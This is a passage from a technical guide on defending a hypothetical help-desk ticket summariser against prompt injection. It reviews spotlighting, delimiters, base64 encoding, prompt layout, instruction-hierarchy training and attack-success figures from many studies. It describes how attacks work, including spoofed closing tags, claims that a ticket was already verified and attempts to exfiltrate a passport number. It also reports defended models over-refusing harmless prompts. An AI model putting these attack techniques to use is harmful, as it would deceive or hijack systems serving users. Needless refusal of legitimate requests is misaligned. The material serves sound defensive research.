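| Short text, adaptive attack | 90.2% | 4.8% |
| Long text, adaptive attack | 98.9% | 23.2% |

Ranking the passages by similarity alone and keeping the top five left an attack success rate of 7.6% on the short texts, so much of the protection comes from the penalty for variety. On short texts without an attack, the method barely affected accuracy (92.2% against 92.5%). The company's ten old tickets total about 3,000 words, so the long texts are the closer comparison and 23.2% is the more relevant figure for a determined attacker.

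The method offers little protection against planted false facts. Phan and colleagues point out that passages containing them have to be on topic to answer the question, whereas an injected instruction usually introduces a different task. They also warn that code, tables and other structured data may not split into suitable passages, which matters for tickets full of logs.

A request to summarise a ticket has no topic of its own, so the summariser also has to use the new ticket as the query for choosing passages from old ones. The company shouldn't apply the method to the new ticket, because a detail that resembles nothing else in the ticket may be the one an engineer needs.

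### Summarising each ticket separately

If the model reads each document in a separate prompt, text in one document can't directly affect how it reads another. The hard part is combining the results without restoring a hostile document's influence.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, had a model write a separate answer from each of ten passages. One version of their method extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and gives only the common ones to a model that writes the final text. For short biographies written from ten useful answers, a keyword had to appear in at least four, so a single planted passage could add a word only if three other answers also contained it. Another version combines the next-token probabilities that the model assigns when it reads each passage separately.

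This limit makes it possible to prove that, for 26% to 38% of short-answer factual questions, depending on the model, data and version, the answer stays correct whatever a single planted passage contains. When the task was writing biographies, an injected instruction succeeded every time against an undefended Mistral 7B and never against either version of the defence. But even without an attack, the quality of the biographies fell from 78.4 points out of 100 to 71.2 with combined probabilities and 64.8 with keywords, and writing took 1.3 to 1.9 times as long. Xiang and colleagues name summarisation as a task where quality still needs to improve.

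Other ways of combining separate answers worked worse. Korn tested a design in which ten copies of a model each read one passage and then debated the answer. It gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without a planted passage, and the planted passage changed 45.5% of the answers that would otherwise have been right. Since the copies read one another's replies, a false claim could spread through the debate. Korn cautions that the reimplementation differed from the original design, which may explain part of the weakness. In De Stefano and colleagues' tests, a standard procedure that answered from each document separately and then merged the answers was right about 20% of the time without an attack, compared with 75% for a single prompt.

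Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, developed a method specifically for summaries. To judge one source, a model drafts a summary from the others and splits it into individual claims. It then records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim. The source's score is the average of:

agreement with another source on the same claim − agreement between their positions on two different claims

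The subtraction removes credit for indiscriminate agreement. A source that supports every claim would agree with a similar source as often on mismatched claims as on matched ones, so it would score zero. The software drops low-scoring sources and writes the summary from the rest. Jiang and colleagues report that this improved factual accuracy and resistance to manipulation.

The guarantees of methods based on agreement between sources assume that the sources make their errors independently, and a person who files five tickets under different names violates that assumption. These methods are also unsuitable for the new ticket, because its reporter may be the only person who knows when the fault began or what the error message said. They make more sense for old tickets about the same fault, where several customers can confirm that a fix worked.

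The company could use a simpler form of separation, in which a model extracts the fault, its cause and its resolution into a short record when staff close a ticket. Later prompts include this record instead of the ticket. This takes 60,000 model calls a month, whereas summarising each retrieved ticket again for every new one would take 600,000. Ordinary code needs to check these fields as it does any other extracted values, and the person who closes the ticket should check the stated resolution. That check is the best opportunity to catch a planted false fact, because the employee has just worked on the problem.

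### Showing where each statement came from

Guo and Wei tested a citation rule that required the model to rewrite any sentence without a citation. The rule reduced the success of visible commands in the body text by 78%. A sentence that carries out an unrelated command usually has no passage to support it. Paraphrases that go beyond the cited passage can still get through.

Guo and Wei also tested the complete set of defences on 2,350 pages from real blogs, product documentation and forums. The attack success rate fell from 22.7% to 4.3% with fixed attacks and from 28.9% to 5.4% with adapted ones. The adapted attacks came from a prepared set, and Guo and Wei did not test attackers with full knowledge of the system's prompts, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 5.4% of the time. Increasing the number of retrieved passages from three to ten made little difference when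 all the defences were on. Ordinary people wrote many of the pages, as they do tickets, but the system answered questions rather than writing summaries, and the test counted only instructions that the model followed.

A false statement planted in a ticket passes a citation check because the ticket does contain it. The citation still helps readers of the summary see that a proposed fix came from one customer's ticket rather than a reviewed article. The page should show suggestions from old tickets separately from the facts of the new one and label each link with the type of author. Software should take that label from the database and confirm that the cited document was in the prompt, because a model can misstate its sources.

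The software should also record which documents entered each prompt, including those that the summary doesn't cite. If the company discovers the hostile ticket in the example, the company can remove it from the index, then find and regenerate the 300 summaries a month that may contain its claims. The company also has to check the archive for copies of those summaries, or later searches may bring the same claims back.

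## Marking off ticket text inside the prompt

Ticket text that passes the cleaning, the detector and the search filters enters the prompt beside the company's instructions. The company can still mark that text to help the model tell which words came from outside. Most forms of marking take only a few lines of code, and none requires training a model.

### One ticket marked seven ways

Suppose a ticket contains a single sentence: "PDF export stopped working on Tuesday." The table shows what the model would receive with each method.

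| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain warning | The bare sentence, plus a line in the company's instructions that says not to obey anything in the ticket |
| Delimiters or XML tags | `<ticket>PDF export stopped working on Tuesday.</ticket>` |
| Tags with a random suffix | `<ticket-k3v9x2pa>PDF export stopped working on Tuesday.</ticket-k3v9x2pa>` |
| Structured field | `{"source": "customer ticket", "body": "PDF export stopped working on Tuesday."}` |
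| Tool role | The bare sentence, in a message with the role tag for tool output |
| Datamarking | `PDF^export^stopped^working^on^Tuesday.` |
| Encoding (base64) | `UERGIGV4cG9ydCBzdG9wcGVkIHdvcmtpbmcgb24gVHVlc2RheS4=` |

Delimiters are markers before and after the untrusted text that show the model where the ticket begins and ends. With only a plain warning, the model has to infer this. Developers adopted delimiters early, and *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) already lists XML tags and random sequences among those in use.

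A reporter who knows the closing delimiter can type it into the ticket, and whatever follows will then seem to come from the company. A random suffix prevents this if the software generates a new one for every prompt. Eight characters drawn from 26 letters and ten digits give 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible suffixes. The suffix has to be new each time because, as *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) explains, an attacker can look up a fixed list of delimiters in public code or reuse one that the model has repeated in an answer. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) tested scores of delimiters and found that long ones with repeated symbols and explicit labels such as "BEGIN" worked best, so it makes sense to add the random characters to a clear label instead of using them alone.

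The structured field in the table uses JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs. If the ticket contains a quotation mark, the software puts a backslash in front of it, so the ticket can't close the field early. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends JSON for this reason. An ordinary program that reads JSON will always respect the boundary, but a language model has only learned what JSON usually means, so it will probably respect the boundary but might not. Separate fields are also useful for the display name and subject line, which a template might otherwise insert among the instructions.

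The tool role relies on developers training their models to rank roles by authority. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tool messages have no authority, and neither does quoted or untrusted text in any message. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document, and Ye and colleagues found that a ticket's style can outweigh its tag.

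Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so the mark appears throughout the ticket. Encoding goes further by rewriting the text in a form that looks nothing like the company's instructions. Base64, for example, turns every three bytes of text into four characters. The model has to decode the ticket as it reads.

### The first spotlighting experiments

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the name "spotlighting" in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on OpenAI models from 2023. They generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword.

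When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised these documents, the attack succeeded 50% to 60% of the time without a defence. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Adding delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and base64 encoding brought it to zero. When the same model answered questions about the documents, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

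Although delimiters help, Hines and colleagues recommend against using them, because anyone who learns the system prompt can easily write text that contains the delimiters and overrides the instructions. They advise builders to assume that the whole system prompt has leaked, and so to change the datamarking symbol for every prompt. An attack written without spaces would still contain no marks, so they also propose placing the marks at random points between tokens. If the company's software encodes ticket text with a simple letter-substitution cipher, an attacker can write gibberish that the software turns into a readable command. Hines and colleagues recommend base64 instead, because an attacker can't control its output in this way.

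The near-zero rates are limited evidence of protection, because every document used a variation on one simple attack. An attack also counted as successful only if it took over the answer completely, so a proper summary that mentioned the keyword at the end counted as a failed attack. Hines and colleagues report the same trends with a looser definition, but a keyword is still easy to spot. The experiment did not test attacks that produce what looks like a normal summary, such as a hostile ticket that makes an outage sound minor.

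### Google DeepMind's explanation

Hines and colleagues wrote that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. Google DeepMind offered an explanation a year later in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers inserted a special control token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body, and used the system instruction to warn the model about the marked text. The attacks were meant to make Gemini 1.5 email the user's passport number to the attacker.

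Three automatic methods generated the attacks. Actor Critic and TAP produce ordinary language, while Beam Search produces strings of tokens that are meaningless to people. The table gives the success rate of each method's best attack over 500 prompts.

| Attack method | Flash, no marks | Flash, marked | Pro, no marks | Pro, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 97.6% | 3.0% | 98.2% | 33.4% |
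| Beam Search | 84.4% | 0% | 99.4% | 3.4% |
| TAP | 82.4% | 0% | 87.8% | 8.6% |

Some of the protection on Flash, the smaller model, came from empty answers. Under the Actor Critic attack, Flash returned nothing in 67.8% of cases with marks and 7.8% without them. This failure is tolerable in a summariser because the software can withhold the summary and treat the empty answer as a warning. Shi and colleagues saw no significant increase in empty answers on harmless emails.

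They concluded from further tests that the marks work mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack. A mark in the middle of a familiar word splits it into unfamiliar pieces. The model can still work out enough of the meaning to summarise the email, but it is much less likely to treat the text as a command. If this is right, less of the effect comes from labelling the text's source than Hines and colleagues assumed. The 2023 paper on benchmarking defences had already listed splitting words into smaller tokens, without any labelling, as a separate defence.

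Shi and colleagues expect the method to work poorly in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can be a whole word. A help desk can't avoid this problem by serving only English-speaking customers, because an attacker can choose the language. The protection might also weaken as models get better at reading broken text. The higher rates for Pro, the more capable model, fit this prediction, though two models are too few to establish it.

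These attacks had not been optimised against the marks. Shi and colleagues also warn that their results on Gemini 1.5 often conflict with those on Gemini 2.0. A company that uses another provider's model has a further reason for caution, because it would normally have to mark the text with an ordinary character instead of a reserved control token.

### Delimiters compared with reminders

Datamarking has been tested less often than simple delimiters. On AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues compared delimiters with repeating the user's request after the model had read the outside text.

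| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 25.1% | 16.9% |

Repeating the request cut the attack success rate by 43% to 47% on all three models, while delimiters cut it by 12% to 41%. Neither consistently made the models worse at their ordinary tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found repetition more effective than spotlighting on Llama 3.3 70B and two Qwen3 models. On GPT-4o, spotlighting was more effective, lowering the attack success rate from 34.3% to 18.9%, while repetition lowered it to 22.4%.

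In a larger test that combined such methods, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) compared defences for AI agents that work through a computer's command line. The test covered five models and used tasks where attacks often succeeded.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Paraphrasing the outside text | 41.9% |
| Labelled delimiters around each piece of outside text, with a reminder | 25.7% |
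| Brackets around the user's task, with a reminder after each piece of outside text | 14.3% |

The most effective defence marked the trusted text instead of the untrusted text. It put the user's task in brackets, told the model to follow only what was inside them, and repeated the rule after everything the agent read. This would suit a summariser, whose prompt contains one short request and a lot of text from strangers. The brackets would need a random suffix so that someone filing a ticket couldn't imitate them.

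The defences affected the agents' ordinary work unevenly. With the bracketed task, the share of tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. With labelled delimiters, Gemma's share fell by 18.3 points. Some of these differences may arise because Nguyen and colleagues did not run every model on the same tasks. The reported attack success rates may also be too low. A single model judged whether each attack had worked, and in a check against human judgements it missed 24 of 60 successful attacks. The check deliberately included many difficult cases, so the judge probably did better overall. The ranking of the defences is more useful here than the percentages, but it comes from agents that can run commands and may not apply to summarisers.

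Paraphrasing slightly raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. Shi and colleagues had better results, but TAP attacks still succeeded 36% to 40% of the time. Paraphrasing is also a poor choice for tickets because a second model has to read and reword the hostile text, and rewording can damage the exact error message an engineer needs. *PARSE* (2026) adds that paraphrasing rewrites legitimate statements of authority along with the injected ones.

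### Where to put the instructions

Reminders seem to work best close to the untrusted text. When Shi and colleagues added a description of prompt injection to Gemini 1.5 Flash's system instruction, the attack success rate was 98.2%, compared with 98.4% without it. Placing the same description after the email reduced the rate to 63.4%, and adding one example of an attack and how to respond to it reduced it to 19.8%. However, as they strengthened the text after the email, the quality score of summaries of harmless emails fell from 0.29 to 0.20 and then to 0.12.

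The job site Indeed reached a similar conclusion about placement after finding hidden instructions in real résumés. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy studied a model that scores each applicant from 0 to 4 on an employer's criteria, a task much like rating a ticket's priority. They tested ten injections on five OpenAI models with twelve prompt layouts and two output formats, for a total of 1,200 experiments with 50 applicants each. They counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced the share of criteria scored 0, the score for no evidence.

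| Prompt layout | Experiments in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Résumé in a tool message, with no tags or warning | 54% |
| The same, with tags around the résumé | 48% |
| The same, with tags and a general warning in the system message | 30% |
| The same, with tags and a system message stating that this résumé contains an attack | 22% |
| Tags, with the attack warning directly before and after the résumé in the tool message | 12% |
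| Tags, with the attack warning directly before and after the résumé in a user message | 4% |

Tags alone helped very little, and most of the improvement came from the warnings. The smaller differences are unreliable because each row has only 50 experiments. The gap between 12% and 4%, for instance, is a difference of four experiments.

The strongest warning is also untrue for most applicants, because it says the person is trying to manipulate the evaluation. Akdemir and Levy noticed no harm on four of the models, but the fifth, o4-mini, sometimes refused to answer. They did not measure how the warning affected overall score quality. On a help desk, a model given this warning might discount an honest customer's statement that the whole office can't work. Before using such a warning, a company should check that it doesn't lower the priority of genuine urgent tickets.

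A less accusatory method is to ask the model to report whether the text contains an attempt at manipulation. When Akdemir and Levy added a yes-or-no output field for this, the attack success rate for unprotected résumés fell from 52% to 34% in user messages and from 54% to 34% in tool messages, but rose from 50% to 54% in the system message. The field adds a few tokens, and the software can use it as another signal to withhold a summary.

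It is less clear whether a ticket should go in a tool message. Anthropic advises developers to put outside content only in tool results, because it trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions there. But *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) tested this layout on seven models that graded other models' answers, and found that it did not broadly help. When the task was to mark a maths answer right or wrong, the layout usually made attacks more successful.

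In the paper's tests of GPT-5.4 on that task, an attacking model revised its text over seven rounds, and the researchers repeated this search 18 times for each layout. At the 75th percentile of these searches, the attack success rate was 97% with the answer in a tool message and 86% with warnings added to that layout. The rate was zero with the answer in a user message and a warning in the system message. One possible reason is that tool output in training is usually correct, so models learn to treat it as correct. The successful attacks often included a claim that someone had already checked the answer. A hostile ticket could similarly include a claim that another team has verified the customer's identity.

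Grading a maths answer differs from summarising a ticket, and in a small follow-up on GPT-5.4-mini the disadvantage of tool messages disappeared when the model reasoned for longer. A sensible approach is to start with the provider's recommended layout and compare it with the alternative on the company's own test tickets.

For the hypothetical company, a reasonable order would be:

1. The system message gives the task, explains the marks and says that instructions inside them are material to report.
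2. The new ticket and any old ones follow, each in its own marked block with a label for its source.
3. A final user message repeats the request in a sentence or two.

Ending the prompt with the company's request fits OpenAI's rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. If the model mistakes a sentence in the ticket for a user's instruction, the company's request still comes later. Laddha and colleagues found that some models give more weight to whatever comes first, so the request should appear at both the start and the end of the prompt. Anthropic also warns against putting the company's instructions inside a tool result, because Claude may ignore them or report them as an injection.

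### What the marks cost

The hypothetical company's prompt has 600 tokens of instructions and 4,400 tokens of ticket text. Shi and colleagues estimate that their marks roughly double the number of untrusted tokens:

600 + (2 × 4,400) = 9,400 tokens

The prompt grows by 88%, from 5,000 tokens to 9,400. At 60,000 tickets a month, the company's monthly input rises from 300 million tokens to 564 million. The estimate is plausible for a single ticket. A 400-token ticket has about 1,600 characters, so a mark after every eighth character adds 200 marks, and the words they split account for the rest of the increase.

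Most of the extra tokens come from old tickets. If the company had already removed them from the prompt, marking would lengthen it only from 1,000 tokens to 1,400. Random tags and reminders also add far fewer tokens. If a reminder takes 50 tokens, placing it once at the end brings the full prompt to 5,050 tokens, and repeating it after each of the eleven tickets brings it to 5,550. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version that repeats the entire task after every tool response, which adds more tokens if the task description is long.

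Encoding has its own drawbacks. Microsoft offers spotlighting as an optional preview feature that converts documents to base64. The company warns that this increases the number of tokens and can push large documents over the input limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its answer, which would confuse readers of a ticket summary.

The evidence suggests that marks do little harm to output quality on ordinary prose. Hines and colleagues found no loss from datamarking on four standard tests of reading and language with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Encoding badly reduced that model's performance, while GPT-4 handled it well on most tests. When Shi and colleagues scored 10,000 summaries of harmless spam emails, Flash averaged 0.287 with and without marks, and Pro fell slightly from 0.297 without marks to 0.285 with them.

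Bug reports are harder to mark because spaces and symbols can carry meaning. In some programming languages, indentation determines what the code does, and logs often use spaces or tabs to separate columns. If the software replaces all this whitespace with one symbol, the model can no longer tell the different kinds apart. The symbol may also occur in the code. The caret in the table above, for example, is an operator in several languages. Hines and colleagues suggest using a character from a part of the Unicode standard that no ordinary text uses. The software can then safely delete that character from the ticket before adding its own marks.

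"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" acknowledges that datamarking may not work for code and suggests encoding instead. But a model that makes a small decoding mistake could change a digit in an error code. Exempting code blocks from marking would be worse, because an attacker could put a malicious instruction in one. A simpler solution is to send less code to the model. Ordinary software can pick out the error lines and leave the full log for the engineer to open. The software can also check that every number, date and error code in the summary appears in the original ticket, which would catch many copying errors, whatever their cause.

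Marking should be the last step before the software assembles the prompt, because detectors and search indexes work on normal text and the cleaning program might remove the marks as suspicious characters. The software should also remove any marks the model copies into its summary, or they will end up in the ticket field and later prompts.

### When marking is enough

Hines and colleagues compare prompt injection with a problem in early telephone networks, which sent control tones and conversations over the same line. Engineers moved the tones to frequencies that voices rarely reach, so ordinary speech stopped triggering the equipment. But some people imitated the tones to make free calls. The lasting solution was to send control signals over a separate channel, which current language models don't have.

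Marking ticket text works best when nobody is trying to get past the marks, as with an honest bug report full of commands. The model then only needs help telling the engineer's steps from its own instructions. Marking also stops many copied attacks with little effort. The hypothetical company should therefore use random tags and a closing reminder on every ticket, and add datamarking only if its own tests show enough benefit to justify the extra tokens.

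The company can't count on marks to stop someone who keeps trying. In the LLMail-Inject contest, more than half of the teams that attacked spotlighting at the hardest level beat it. *PARSE* points out that marks also provide no useful signal when the planted text reads like the rest of the document. They therefore do little against false facts.

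## Choosing a model trained to ignore instructions in data

How well marks and reminders work depends on how the model responds to them. Developers can improve its response by training it on prompts that contain planted instructions, paired with answers that ignore those instructions. A company that buys access to a commercial model usually can't do this training, so it has to choose a model whose developer has done it. A company that runs an open model can train it or download a version that others have trained.

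### How the training works

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to rank instructions by their source. In some training examples, a lower-ranked source conflicted with the user's request, such as a search result containing a command the user hadn't given. The target answer was the one the model would have produced without that command. In other examples, the lower-ranked instruction suited the task, such as a customer asking a sales assistant to reply in Spanish, and the target answer followed it. Without these examples, the model might learn to ignore customers' legitimate requests along with attackers' commands.

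GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models in the LLMail-Inject contest, was trained to ignore instructions in data. Teams beat it less often than they beat Phi-3, and Abdelnabi and colleagues think the training may be the reason. They also suspect that the training works less well in long prompts, because teams had the least success against GPT-4o-mini when the prompt held only two emails. The position of the attacker's email also varied between levels, so prompt length may not be the cause. Even so, the result is another small reason to leave old tickets out of the prompt.

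StruQ, a method from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, combines training with reserved separators. Special tokens mark where the instructions and the data begin, and software deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. Developers then fine-tune the model, meaning that they train it further, on examples with a planted instruction in the data. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe the aim as making the answer to a clean prompt likely even when the prompt is contaminated. In simplified form, training minimises:

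loss = −log P(clean answer | prompt with planted instruction)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives the clean answer a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it gives it 90%. The model was trained with the separators, unlike the random tags in an ordinary prompt.

StruQ's examples show the model only what it should write. SecAlign also shows it what to avoid, by pairing each safe answer with an unsafe one that obeys the planted instruction. Training then raises this score:

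score = log(new ÷ old probability of the safe answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the unsafe answer)

If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the score is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39. Measuring the change from the original model helps preserve the model's other behaviour. Meta SecAlign applies the method to two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and gives untrusted data a separate role in the prompt.

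ASIDE changes the model's design as well as its training. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" starts out as the same list of numbers whether it comes from the company or from a ticket. ASIDE pairs up the numbers for each data token and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The model then trains on ordinary examples and can learn to treat the two versions differently. A related design, instructional segment embedding, adds a learned list of numbers for each rank of instruction. Like datamarking, both methods mark every word of the ticket, but they don't change the text, so they should suit tickets full of code. They require control over the model's internals, so a company can't add them to a commercial service.

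### Training Gemini on successful attacks

The methods above mostly use simple, prepared injections. Shi and colleagues instead trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that programs had refined until they worked. They generated varied conversations in which the model used tools and had access to private data, then inserted many thousands of successful injections produced by their automatic attack methods.

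To get a good answer for each example, the researchers added a warning to the end of the prompt and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A separate model removed any answer that didn't fit the user's request. This step matters for summaries because a refusal would also defeat the attack. Google DeepMind fine-tuned the model on the remaining answers and added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes.

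The researchers then ran new attacks on the new model, trying to make it send out a user's passport number. Its training had included the tool for sending email but not the one for editing calendar events.

| Route and attack method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
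| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Beam Search, which produces meaningless strings, almost stopped working. Attacks in ordinary language remained much more effective, and these are the kind an attacker is likely to put in a ticket.

Before running these attacks, Shi and colleagues had tried 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. A buyer who sees only a vendor's results on old attacks could overestimate a model's robustness in the same way.

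Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced the attack success rate from the 94.6% in the table to 6.2%. The same warning had reduced Gemini 2.0's rate to 10.8%, so most of the protection in this case came from the prompt. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may be too closely suited to their simple test, in which the attacker needed only one extra tool call.

They also report that the training did not noticeably harm general performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. That is reassuring about ordinary chat, but voters may not notice when a ticket summary omits an error code.

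### Contest attacks on later models

After LLMail-Inject, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed its attacks on models that had not been used in it. No separate detector was running, and an attack counted as successful if the model sent the unauthorised email. The table compares the results with success rates on fixed tests, which typically contain 100 to 1,000 attacks built from templates.

| Model | Fixed tests | Replayed contest attacks |
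|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0–22% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Not reported | 47.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Under 5% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | At most 0.2% | 22.8% |

Meta SecAlign was trained specifically to resist this kind of attack, and the problem looked nearly solved on AgentDojo and on the separation test by Zverev and colleagues. But people competing for prizes wrote emails that got through about a third of the time. Many of these emails read like ordinary office messages, whereas template attacks tend to be easy to recognise. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini received the emails in tool messages, the lowest-ranked role, so putting untrusted text in the user message did not cause their failures.

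The replay is good evidence that attacks carry over between models. Someone with the published collection could try several of its attacks on a new summariser without any skill. If each attack independently had a 22.8% chance of success, at least one in a set of ten would succeed 92% of the time (1 − 0.772¹⁰). The real chance is probably lower, because many attacks share a technique and would fail together.

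The replay doesn't measure how well a determined attacker would do against GPT-5, since the participants had revised their emails against GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3. Revising them against GPT-5 would presumably raise the rate. The replay also can't isolate the effect of training, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in its design and use of reasoning as well. The attacks are now public, so a future model might score well because its developer trained on them.

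To get attacks that no model had seen, the researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the contest's successful techniques into 12 families and write 500 new injections. Ninety of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and ten on GPT-5.2 (2%). These are success rates for first drafts, since nobody revised the injections that failed. The difference is large enough to matter to a company that wants to save money by using a small model.

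Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested the original attacks on a data analysis assistant that had to summarise the topics in a file of emails. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 58% in the email assistant. This variant is the closest to a ticket summariser, although an attack still counted as successful only if the assistant sent an email.

### Models that learn the look of an attack

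A model can score well on injection tests by learning what attacks usually look like instead of learning whose instructions to follow. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts by giving trained models only harmless text. They compared the original Llama 3 and Mistral models with versions trained with StruQ and SecAlign.

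In one test, each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions, and the model was supposed to answer both. The table shows the results for questions from MMLU, a collection covering 57 subjects.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused | Second question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
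| Mistral, original | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

The trained models handled the first question much as before but often refused the second. Li and colleagues attribute the refusals to training examples in which the attack usually comes late in the prompt. When they put five questions in one prompt, the StruQ version of Mistral answered later questions less often.

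Li and colleagues did not test summaries, so their result doesn't apply directly to tickets. A summariser isn't supposed to answer a question in a ticket, so declining to do so is correct. But the same habit could make it skip the end of a long thread, where the reporter may have added that the fault has spread to another office. Meta SecAlign's training placed injections at both ends of the data, which should weaken this habit, but the study did not include that model.

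Another test used 113 harmless prompts containing words that often occur in attacks, such as "override" and "sudo", a command that runs a program with administrator rights. Llama 3 refused 7% of these prompts before training, 12% after StruQ and 16% after SecAlign. For Mistral, the rate rose from 3% to 15% with StruQ and fell to zero with SecAlign. Separate detectors did much worse. One of them, LakeraGuard, flagged 59% of the prompts, compared with 9% of ordinary harmless text. The study's headline figure of up to 50% more false refusals comes from this detector, not the trained models.

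Both words are common in bug reports about servers. If a tenth of the hypothetical company's 60,000 monthly tickets contain words like these, and the model refuses 12 percentage points more of them, 720 more tickets a month would have no summary.

Li and colleagues also found lower accuracy on exam subjects far from the defensive training material. They did not compare familiar and unfamiliar topics directly, so some of this loss may come from the position effect. The StruQ version of Llama 3 wrote noticeably shorter answers, and a builder should watch for this because an incomplete summary can seem efficient.

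### More training attacks, weaker protection

Training on a few attack patterns leads to shortcuts, so He et al. tested whether training on more attacks would fix this. They ran two automatic attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks for AI agents. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each tool's injections and tested them on 40 other tasks with three unfamiliar attack methods. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, for which the two sets of injections were closer in size.

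The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three methods hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four cases. But two of those three differences are only one or two tasks, and even the gap between 11 and 19 could be partly due to chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The table therefore tests known weak spots. It also compares only trained agents, so it doesn't show that training made an agent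 weaker than it would have been without training.

The experiment suggests that the number of training attacks is not a good measure of protection. He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools receive rewards for variety, but they can earn them just by changing the wording. A vendor that advertises training on a million attacks should be able to say how many different techniques those attacks use.

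PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, sorts working attacks by technique and rewards its attack tool for finding new ones. It then trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. Fixed attacks almost never succeeded against the resulting agents, but attackers who revised their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

The ordinary training had also made the agents less useful. Without any attack, Qwen3-4B originally completed 62% of 97 tasks. After reinforcement learning it completed 55% or 61%, depending on the collection, and after fine-tuning 49% or 54%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 40% to as little as 15%. With PIPETTE, Qwen3-4B instead completed 65%. These were small models doing work with several steps, so a large model writing a single paragraph should lose less. The company would have to test this.

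### Figures for current models

Commercial developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to figures OpenAI released on 7 October 2026. The indirect figure is the relevant one for tickets. If the hypothetical company's six hostile tickets a month succeeded 2.87% of the time, about one attack would succeed every six months. That estimate holds only if the company's attackers resemble those in OpenAI's test.

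Anthropic's recent results are similar. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5, working as a browser agent, resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. With that sample size, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.3%. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8.

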